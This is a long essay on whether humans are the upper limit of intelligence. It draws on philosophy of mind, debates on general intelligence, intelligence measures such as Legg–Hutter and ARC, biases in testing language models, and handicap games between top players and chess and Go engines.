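Even if people can carry out any computation in principle, they may be far too slow for it to matter. Suppose that somebody works through a program by hand at one step a second, without ever stopping, and that the program has 10¹⁵ steps. There are about 31.6 million seconds in a year, so the work would take:

10¹⁵ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 32 million years

Carlsmith estimates that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a brain. By that estimate, this person would have simulated about one second of another person's thinking.

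Deutsch replies that nobody has to carry out the steps by hand. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second finishes in one second, and people have used tools to think since they invented writing. He quotes a remark attributed to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

This reply is sufficient for getting an answer, but Deutsch's claim is about understanding, and a person who owns the computer may not understand what it has done. A reader in the online discussion of his book compared the situation to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a huge rulebook. The replies are perfect, but the person doesn't know what any of them mean. The reader suggested that perhaps the room as a whole understands Chinese, but the person doesn't.

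Deutsch argues that understanding something rarely requires following every step, which is a good answer for many cases. A meteorologist can understand why a storm is coming without checking the billions of sums behind the forecast. Deutsch told Patel that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could calculate, people could still write it down and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions, but they could still understand the law.

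Some explanations may be too long for a person to take in. Harris asked about aliens who might find us as hard to teach as chickens, and Deutsch considered the case in which their knowledge takes up a terabyte, more than he supposed a brain could hold. A terabyte of plain English text is about 170 billion words, which would take about 1,300 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

Deutsch answers that people could enlarge their brains. Perhaps they could, but his argument gives little support to the practical form of the endpoint claim, which is about what humans can achieve as they are.

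Timing also matters. Harris imagined artificial minds no cleverer than people but a million times faster, which would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that they would have to get through the first year before the other 19,999, and that people could keep up by using the same technology in their own brains. Harris asked what would happen if brain implants proved harder to build than AI. Deutsch thought this a bit implausible, but AI has since advanced much faster than implants. Implants now help some paralysed people control computers, but none is known to speed up a healthy person's thinking.

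Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. In an American literacy survey, 21% to 24% of adults scored at the lowest level, where people struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with brain damage, if they adopted the culture that makes such things learnable. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. He added that his own relatives had quickly learned unfamiliar languages when they had to migrate.

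Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that the twins share. But nobody has identified such a trait, and inherited differences between brains seem a simpler explanation. Those differences might be only in speed and memory, which would not contradict Deutsch's theory. But if such small differences affect what people learn in a lifetime, the much larger ones between people and machines could matter far more.

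### Truths that people might never grasp

Someone with a limited mind may be unable to notice its limits. In chapter VI of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can talk, reason and make discoveries, but they will never understand the general theory of relativity. If everyone were like this, a thoughtful person might wonder whether there were truths that none of them could ever grasp. He would be right, although he couldn't give an example. Nagel thought that ordinary adults might be limited in the same way compared with some higher kind of mind.

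A bright nine-year-old can follow simple rules with a pencil and paper, so Nagel's people are universal computers in the same sense as adults. They show that a mind can be universal in that sense and still have limits to what it understands. Deutsch could reply that their brains are defective and that surgery or extra memory would cure them. But they would not think of themselves as defective, since everyone they knew would be the same. Adults who have never met a higher mind can't rule out a similar limitation in themselves.

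Three years later, Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* called such limits cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to any property or theory that its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, such as what an electron is. McGinn saw no reason to expect humans to be free of such limits. He added that a creature's inability to conceive of something doesn't make that thing unreal or magical, just as ultraviolet light is real even though people can't see it.

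McGinn drew on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. Chomsky thought children learn languages so quickly because they are born with a strong bias towards languages of a certain design. The same bias would make a language of a very different design hard or impossible for them to learn in the normal way. If people have a similar inborn talent for science, it probably also leaves some things hard or impossible for them to understand.

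McGinn's own example was consciousness. He was sure that some natural property of the brain explains why people have experiences, but thought they could never discover it. By examining your own pain, you can learn what pain is like, but not how nerve cells produce it. Examining the brain reveals cells and signals, and McGinn argued that nothing of that sort would explain the pain either. He also considered bats, which find their way by listening for echoes. A full theory of consciousness would explain what this is like for the bat, and McGinn thought no one could understand that part without having had such experiences.

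The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that observing the brain can lead only to the kinds of concepts scientists already have. Physicists have often invented concepts, such as fields and curved space, that go well beyond what people can perceive. McGinn admitted that earlier pessimists had been wrong. John Locke believed that people would never have a true science of matter, but physicists have since developed a very good one. Asier Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that cognitive closure is an intuition, not an argument, and that it fits badly with the history of ideas.

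That history is some evidence that human understanding reaches further than the pessimists expected. But it can't show that human understanding has no limits, because people can list only the successes. If someone could state and explain a truth, it wouldn't be beyond human understanding. So we would expect to have no clear examples of truths beyond our understanding, whether Deutsch or McGinn is right.

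The philosopher Donald Davidson had already questioned, in 1974, whether it makes sense to talk about concepts wholly beyond our own. Suppose that visitors from space make noises that nobody could ever translate. Davidson argued that people would then have no grounds for calling the noises a language rather than something like birdsong. To treat them as speech, a listener has to connect them with things the visitors believe and want, which itself means translating a good deal.

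Davidson's argument is strongest against minds that have nothing in common with ours. Nagel's nine-year-olds could translate most of what an ordinary adult told them about food or the weather. They would then have good reason to think her remarks about relativity meant something too, especially if she used the theory to build working navigation satellites. Davidson thought that even in partial cases like this, nobody could clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Even if he was right, the children still wouldn't understand relativity. An AI trained on human writing could be in the adult's position, since people would understand much of what it said.

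Nagel accused Davidson of idealism, the view that what exists depends on what minds can conceive. In *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos*, Alan Thomas describes Nagel's own position as a refusal to limit reality to what humans can grasp. The charge may be too strong. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* distinguishes the claim that people can translate every true sentence of another language from the claim that they could conceive of everything that exists. Nagel attributes the second claim to Davidson because Davidson accepts the first. But even if Davidson is right about translation, there might be things that no speaker of any language has ever described, and some of them could be beyond human understanding.

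### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was leaving his post as a senior scientist at Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play poorly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

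The Legg–Hutter score measures universal intelligence, which is performance across all computable tasks. Hassabis agreed that every finite system must specialise to some degree. He used "general intelligence" to mean only the ability, in principle, to learn anything computable. He described human brains and the largest AI models as approximate Turing machines, and found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build airliners.

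His argument has the same gap as Deutsch's. Turing showed that a universal computer can run any program it is given, but that result doesn't cover learning, which means finding the right program from experience and may be much harder. Given enough time, a person could follow a chess program by hand without ever becoming able to discover that program or play as well without it.

LeCun developed his side in a February 2026 paper he co-wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues. They consider two things people may mean by calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated person can do many different things, such as plan a journey, use tools and recognise faces. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that both descriptions take their tasks from human life, so it is unsurprising that humans do well on them.

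They support this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers, and the reverse. Walking across a cluttered room feels simple because evolution improved animal movement over hundreds of millions of years. Multiplying long numbers feels hard because our ancestors never needed to do it, although a calculator does it easily. How difficult a task feels to us is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it really is.

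Their other point is that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a control panel with 100 lamps, each on or off, can show about 10³⁰ patterns. A rule that labels every pattern "safe" or "dangerous" involves that many two-way choices, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to a power of about 10³⁰. Nearly all these rules have no regularity, so a person could learn one only by memorising the label for every pattern.

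This shows that humans aren't universal in the strong sense, but Hassabis had not said that they were. No machine could memorise the list either, so it gives machines no advantage. Better evidence comes from useful tasks that some animal or machine does well and people do badly. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which bats use to hunt insects in the dark. Even this example partly supports Hassabis, since some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes. Humans can learn a wide range of skills, but they can't learn all of them to a high standard.

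How general humans are therefore depends on whether one counts the tasks they can learn at all or only those they can learn to do well. Neither count sets an upper limit for machines. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. He thinks current language models lack important abilities such as planning, so reaching that point will take new methods. He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because it makes no assumption about human intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers aim for systems that can learn to outdo people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge these systems by how quickly they learn.

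Hassabis can accept all this too. If a brain is an approximate Turing machine with limited time and memory, a machine with more of both could do better. He said that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's play may fall short of the best possible because of these limits. Deutsch told Harris that artificial minds could differ from people in speed, memory and the quality of their knowledge.

A machine that learned medicine in an afternoon and then diagnosed patients better than any doctor would therefore fit all three views. LeCun expects people would still decide what such machines work on, as a professor may direct students who are cleverer than she is. Deutsch would expect doctors to be able to understand whatever the machine discovered, given enough time and better tools, but McGinn would not assume they could.

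## Human tests as the measure of machine intelligence

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about how general the human mind is, but both thought that a machine could be more intelligent than a person. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) had argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence consists of many separate abilities. He wrote that people instead picture it as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals at the quiet end and geniuses at the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine a machine beyond the geniuses. If Kelly is right, no test could show that a machine had passed the human level in general.

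### Three agents and four tests

In the full version of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium, Kelly challenges readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, which nobody has a measure for doing. By his account, a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could, though it is poor at most things people find easy. Like Lineweaver, he rejects the idea of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species has been evolving for equally long, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. That is true, but equally evolved species can still differ in a particular ability, as a cheetah and a tortoise do in speed.

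To see how far Kelly's argument goes, suppose a person and two AI systems take four tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Arithmetic | Recalling text | Planning | Reading faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 30 | 80 | 90 |
| System A | 100 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| System B | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

System A beats the person on two tests and loses on the other two. The scores alone don't determine which is more intelligent, because their average depends on how much each test counts. With equal weights, A leads 60 to 55. If planning and reading faces count for 40% each and the other two tests for 10% each, the person leads 73 to 39. Kelly's argument works here because somebody has to choose the weights.

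System B beats the person on every test. Its lead in a weighted average, with weights w₁ to w₄, is:

w₁(60 − 20) + w₂(70 − 30) + w₃(90 − 80) + w₄(100 − 90)

Every bracket is positive, so B scores higher than the person whatever the weights are. We can therefore call B more intelligent than the person, at least on these tests, without putting the four abilities on one scale. The order of A and B still depends on the weights. B leads by 80 to 60 with equal weights, but A leads by 81 to 71 if arithmetic and recall count for 40% each.

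The computer scientist Ed Felten made this reply to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. His example was major-league baseball players, who are far better than he is at every skill their position requires. He expects machines to surpass people gradually, one ability after another.

Decision theorists call this kind of superiority dominance. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that one option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible situation and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees that people should reject dominated options when they can identify them. Usually, no single option among those that remain is best.

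Kelly himself predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". This makes clear sense only if an entity *could* do everything better, so he seems to accept one sense in which a machine might be smarter than people. He doubts it will happen because engineers must make trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs, but none very well. However, trade-offs limit what engineers can get from fixed resources. A new phone can be faster than an old one, store more and run longer on a charge. One AI system can also contain many specialised programs and another that chooses between them.

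In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a more careful version of Kelly's view. They accept that an intelligence can be more or less general, but argue that any single score for it would be arbitrary, since an equally plausible formula would give a very different number. They also expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from a brain.

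If they are right, no machine will surpass people in every domain. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, and the choice of weights matters much less for a system that meets it. Suppose a system beats people by 20 points on 99 tests and loses by 50 points on one. People score higher overall only if that one test carries more than two-sevenths (about 29%) of the total weight. Anyone who chose such weights would have to explain why one test in a hundred deserves so much.

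Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence, but if there is no single scale, there is no single maximum to reach. He could mean the maximum for each ability separately, but his own examples of squirrels and calculators count against that.

### A measure without humans in it

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to choose the weights without referring to people. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or world that responds to what the agent does and sometimes rewards it. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the player wins them by guessing how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. An intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change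 the guess.

Their measure adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which by definition never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

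Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A simple learner that earned rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 would score about 0.128. A specialist that earned nothing in the first two and the full reward in the third would score about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low rank to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chess is a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue could do nothing useful in any other.

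Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it continues with 58. They note that intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer, and take this as a sign that intelligence includes using Occam's razor. This argument is slightly awkward for a measure that is supposed to be independent of humans, since people wrote those tests for other people.

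Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Legg and Hutter have a partial answer. There are infinitely many environments and only a limited number have short descriptions, so any weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero as the descriptions get longer. But that doesn't explain why each extra bit of description should halve the weight, so Dominitz and Manski are right that the exact formula needs a further reason.

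Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can determine which will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing an agent in a random sample of environments.

The measure can't be used directly, but Legg and Hutter prove that the highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but machines could in principle get ever closer to it. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

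Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", which is fair, but it reduces Kelly's problem with weights without solving it. The weight of each task depends on the length of a program that describes it, and that length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the description of chess would be very short, so chess would count for much more and Deep Blue would rise in the ranking. Legg and Hutter recommend using a simple language and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they admit that they have no elegant solution.

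Legg and Hutter, now writing with Genewein and colleagues, use the score only as a guide to what "more intelligent" means as the range of tasks grows. For those who think all computable tasks are too many, they suggest counting only tasks of current or future human interest. AIXI would then lose many of its optimality guarantees, and people would again decide which tasks matter.

### Chollet's case for a human frame of reference

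François Chollet, who published an essay against an intelligence explosion in 2017, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a stated range of tasks. He thinks tasks relevant to humans are the only range researchers can yet assess meaningfully. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all minds and calls an anthropocentric frame of reference "not only legitimate" but "necessary". Because he gives a reason for using this frame, it isn't an anthropocentric assumption.

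He also doesn't think human intelligence is very general. People shown a few towns on a map can quickly find nearly the shortest route through all of them. When they have to find the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited town. They are good at shape puzzles in two dimensions, worse in three, and nearly helpless in four.

He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much it practised and how unfamiliar the tasks are. If two people take up the violin with equal knowledge and practise for the same number of hours, the more intelligent one, in this sense, will play better. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase it with more training. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play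 and beat top players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), therefore uses puzzles that require only knowledge he believes people are born with, such as basic ideas about objects, small numbers and shapes. Neither people nor machines should gain an advantage from having read more books.

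In Chollet's proposal, humans determine which questions are on the test, but not the highest possible score. He says there is no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is an upper bound, and that people may build systems that learn more efficiently than humans or across a wider range.

The proposal can still make machines look less able than they are. It would give no credit to a machine that handled four dimensions as easily as people handle two. Goldfeder and colleagues, by contrast, would count useful tasks that people can't do. The practical form of the endpoint claim also depends more on results than on efficiency. If a machine needs a million scans to learn to detect a disease better than any doctor, it has learned inefficiently, but patients should still prefer its diagnosis.

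Some researchers would rely less on human tests. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) list five assumptions that may be holding back the development of language models, including the belief that these models should take tests designed for people.

### Two ways to misread a result

Millière and Rathkopf describe two anthropocentric biases in tests of language models. They start by distinguishing competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does in a particular test. For example, a student who knows the subject may fail an exam because of nerves.

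Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. In one study, people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

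Language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Their scores fell when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet, which the two researchers took as evidence that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models at that time did badly unless they could run a program. This explanation may be right, but a defender can find an excuse for almost any failure. A fair check is to help the model count and see whether its score recovers.

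In a later version of their paper, Millière and Rathkopf add computing time as a possible cause of failure. The same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can reason for longer. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars "because the ___ were too big". After a few steps of processing it favoured "jars", but with more steps it switched to "glow sticks".

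The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be real competence, however well it works. Millière and Rathkopf give addition as an example. Researchers have examined small networks that learned clock arithmetic, in which five hours after nine is two. Some had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and combine rotations. Few people would add that way, but unlike a table of memorised sums, the method gives correct answers for sums the network has never seen. Millière and Rathkopf would count this as real competence because the method is general.

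Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply similar reasoning to strange mistakes. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody infers from this that they lack general intelligence. Yet if a program that usually recognises objects confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle, critics may conclude that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that although language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests, this doesn't show that they can do the many other things that people with those scores can do.

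Chollet explains why that inference works better for people than for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have been able to learn difficult things, and could probably have learned others. A chess program may have no such ability. A human test can therefore overstate a machine's ability as well as understate it.

Some tests don't match human judgment. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine widely used AI tests of social understanding, moral judgment, humour and similar subjects. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A model that always gave the official answer would score far above people without necessarily understanding anyone better.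 Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems from "human-like" ones, which share people's doubts and errors. Only the human level matters for the claim that humans are the final stage of intelligence, and where a question has no correct answer, it is unclear what scoring better than people would mean.

### Human units without a human limit

Engineers still measure engines in horsepower, a unit that James Watt popularised to compare steam engines with horses, and many engines are far stronger than any horse. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to measure mental abilities in a similar way. They set the difficulty of a task by the share of the world's population that could do it:

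level = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share and B sets the size of each step. If B is 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task, one in a hundred a level 2 task, and one in a thousand a level 3 task. Each of 18 kinds of ability or knowledge has its own scale, so a system gets a profile instead of a single score, and no one has to choose weights. A system ahead of people on all 18 scales would be like System B in the table.

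Nobody can test the whole world, so Romero and colleagues started with published results from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. A language model rated how much of each ability each question required. Several models then estimated how many people worldwide would answer each question correctly, given who had taken the test and how well they had done.

To check such estimates, Romero and colleagues gave models the results of one group, such as younger people, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions were wrong by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren, they were wrong by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The group's own results, without adjustment, had a correlation of about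 0.83, so on this measure the models' adjustments made the estimates worse. Neither check shows that the models can estimate results for the whole world, which nobody has measured.

The size of the steps also differed greatly between scales. For "volume", the amount of material a task involves, B was about 32, so each step up reduces the number of people who can do the task to about one thirty-second. For comprehension, B was about 1, so questions rated as harder were hardly any harder for people. An AI system at level 4 on both scales would therefore be exceptional by human standards in volume but perhaps ordinary in comprehension. Romero and colleagues want to correct for this difference before comparing abilities, and to write harder questions where the upper levels are too easy.

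Their highest level at present is 5. With B at 10, about one person in 100,000, or 80,000 people worldwide, would succeed at a task of that level, so it is far from the limit of human ability. The formula allows higher levels, but at about 9.9 only one person in 8 billion would succeed. Beyond that, researchers could no longer use human results to measure how much harder one task is than another, and would have to rely on descriptions of what each task demands. In games, they can also have programs play against each other, even when no person can beat them.

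## Chess and Go: how far play can go beyond the best humans

Chess and Go are good places to look for a human limit, because people have studied both for centuries and professionals train from childhood. If long practice brings people close to the best possible performance at any difficult task, it should have done so in these games. Games between programs can also measure skill well above the human level.

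### What people expected of the machines

Some early forecasts about chess expected computers to beat the best humans too soon, and others assumed this would require general intelligence. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took almost forty. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everybody would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue, the computer that eventually beat the world champion, could only play chess.

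Garry Kasparov beat an early version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and narrowly lost the rematch in 1997. One short match doesn't settle who is stronger, and according to Team Liquid, top grandmasters could still compete with machines for about another decade. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore dates the point when machines surpassed the best humans to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014.

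Go looked much harder for computers than chess. A player usually has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write rules for judging who was ahead. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat the best human players. Nineteen years later, in 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1, and in 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

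AlphaGo started by studying human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed the best humans by learning only from games against itself. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) notes that in October 2017 AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. AlphaZero used the same method to surpass the best humans at chess, reaching a rating just under 3500 that year.

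### What a rating gap means

Chess ratings use the Elo system, which gives each player a number for playing strength. From two players' ratings one can calculate the expected score between them, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

In 2020 the best engine (as chess players call their programs) had a rating of 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's record. If we round the gap to 700, the engine's expected score is:

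1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−700/400)) = 1 ÷ 1.018 ≈ 0.98

In a hundred games, Carlsen at his best might then hope for four draws and lose the rest.

This figure is less reliable than it looks. Players earn ratings against one another, and top engines play almost entirely against other engines. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating wouldn't change the results it predicts between engines. Those results therefore can't show how far the engines are above people. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), a group that runs matches between engines, rated the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in ordinary chess at fast speeds. On CCRL's separate list for Fischer Random, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, the next version of Stockfish had a rating of 4103. Subtracting a human rating from either number would be a mistake. The formula is also unreliable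 for very large gaps, as one contributor warns in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, a discussion started by Blass.

### Giving away pieces

Handicap games avoid this problem because the engine plays against people. The stronger side starts with fewer pieces, and organisers look for the handicap that makes the match even. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reported in August 2026 that a one-pawn handicap was once enough to give the best humans the advantage, and that engines can now give them about 2.4 pawns. The third pawn is taking a little longer than the first two did, but he thinks it is too early to call this a plateau.

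The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs handicap games for the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, and his estimates fit Alexander's figure. He values a missing knight at about 3 pawns, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), he estimates that in slow chess Leela would evenly match a player rated about 2600 if it started without a knight, and one rated about 2400 if it started without a rook. The best players are rated well above 2600, so they should need a handicap somewhat smaller than a knight to play Leela evenly.

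At the Jerusalem event, Leela started 31 games without one of its rooks against players with an average rating of 2166, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. The players had at least ninety minutes each, while Leela moved at blitz speed (a few minutes for a whole game) and played up to twelve of them at once. There is less evidence about games in which Leela starts without a knight, and only two were played at the event. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) reports that Benjamin, a grandmaster, was leading a slow match at those odds 4–3 in January 2025, with one game to go.

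People do far worse with less time. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a blitz match to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9½–4½ with an extra rook. At an even faster speed, he only drew a match in which Leela started without its queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for any master who could beat Leela over thirty blitz games when it gave up a queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14.

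An AI model that Alexander consulted ruled out any engine ever winning after giving up a queen, and estimated that perfect play would level off at 3 to 5 pawns above grandmasters. Alexander didn't understand its reasons and says he knows nothing about chess. A handicap in pawns means little unless the time limit is also known. The model may be right about slow games between an engine and the very best players, but Nakamura's drawn match suggests its certainty was misplaced for fast ones.

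### How close the machines are to perfect play

Nobody has solved chess, but almost all experts believe that a perfect player with an extra knight would win. A grandmaster who loses with an extra knight must therefore have made serious mistakes, so handicap games are good evidence that the best humans play far from perfectly.

Handicap games are a worse guide to how close engines are to perfect play. In a lost position, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so perfect play gives no basis for choosing one, and the engine needs its opponent to make a mistake. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in handicap games, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away more pawns. An engine could therefore overcome larger handicaps by getting better at provoking mistakes, without getting any closer to perfect play.

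Ratings can also understate differences in skill near the top. Engine games suggest that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* notes that the great majority of top-level engine games are draws. Suppose an engine draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 0.55, which gives it a rating lead of only about 35 points. If the engine drew half its games and lost half, it would be about 190 points behind. The best engines may therefore be near the highest possible rating even if they often choose the wrong move in hard positions.

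Chess engines still make mistakes. In the tests listed in *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026), the latest Stockfish won 8,937 games against other engines, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Engine testers often start games from set openings that may favour one side, but that is unlikely to explain all the losses. The Spectator shows a position that Stockfish evaluated as almost certainly won for White, although Leela had found a fine defence for Black.

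In Go, the final score shows the winner's margin, which makes the distance from perfect play easier to estimate. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*, thinks the program KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because top programs can barely beat one another and most of their errors lose a fraction of a point. That is suggestive, but programs trained in similar ways may share errors that neither side exploits.

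In July 2026 KataGo played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, who started with two stones on the board, a handicap worth about 18.5 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and he thought three would put him ahead. He lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones.

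The conditions helped Shin. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had twenty seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报, 2026). Morse adds that the organisers seem not to have turned on the setting that makes KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. Another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on these terms.

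If two stones is nevertheless about right for Shin, and Morse is right about KataGo, the best human is at most about 33 points from perfect play on a board of 361 points. This estimate is rough because handicaps don't add up exactly.

Morse also disputes the common idea that machines win by calculating more. He thinks Shin read out sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo in this match, but KataGo judged the resulting positions much better. This is only one teacher's view, and KataGo was short of time. If he is right, the machine's lead in Go comes from more than speed and memory, the only advantages a higher mind could have under the impossibility form of the endpoint claim.

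Human players have improved as well. The commentator Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of training with AI, a human would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. AI Impacts suspects that Carlsen's record rating is also partly due to engines. So in 2016, after centuries of study, the best players were still below the level that humans could reach.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

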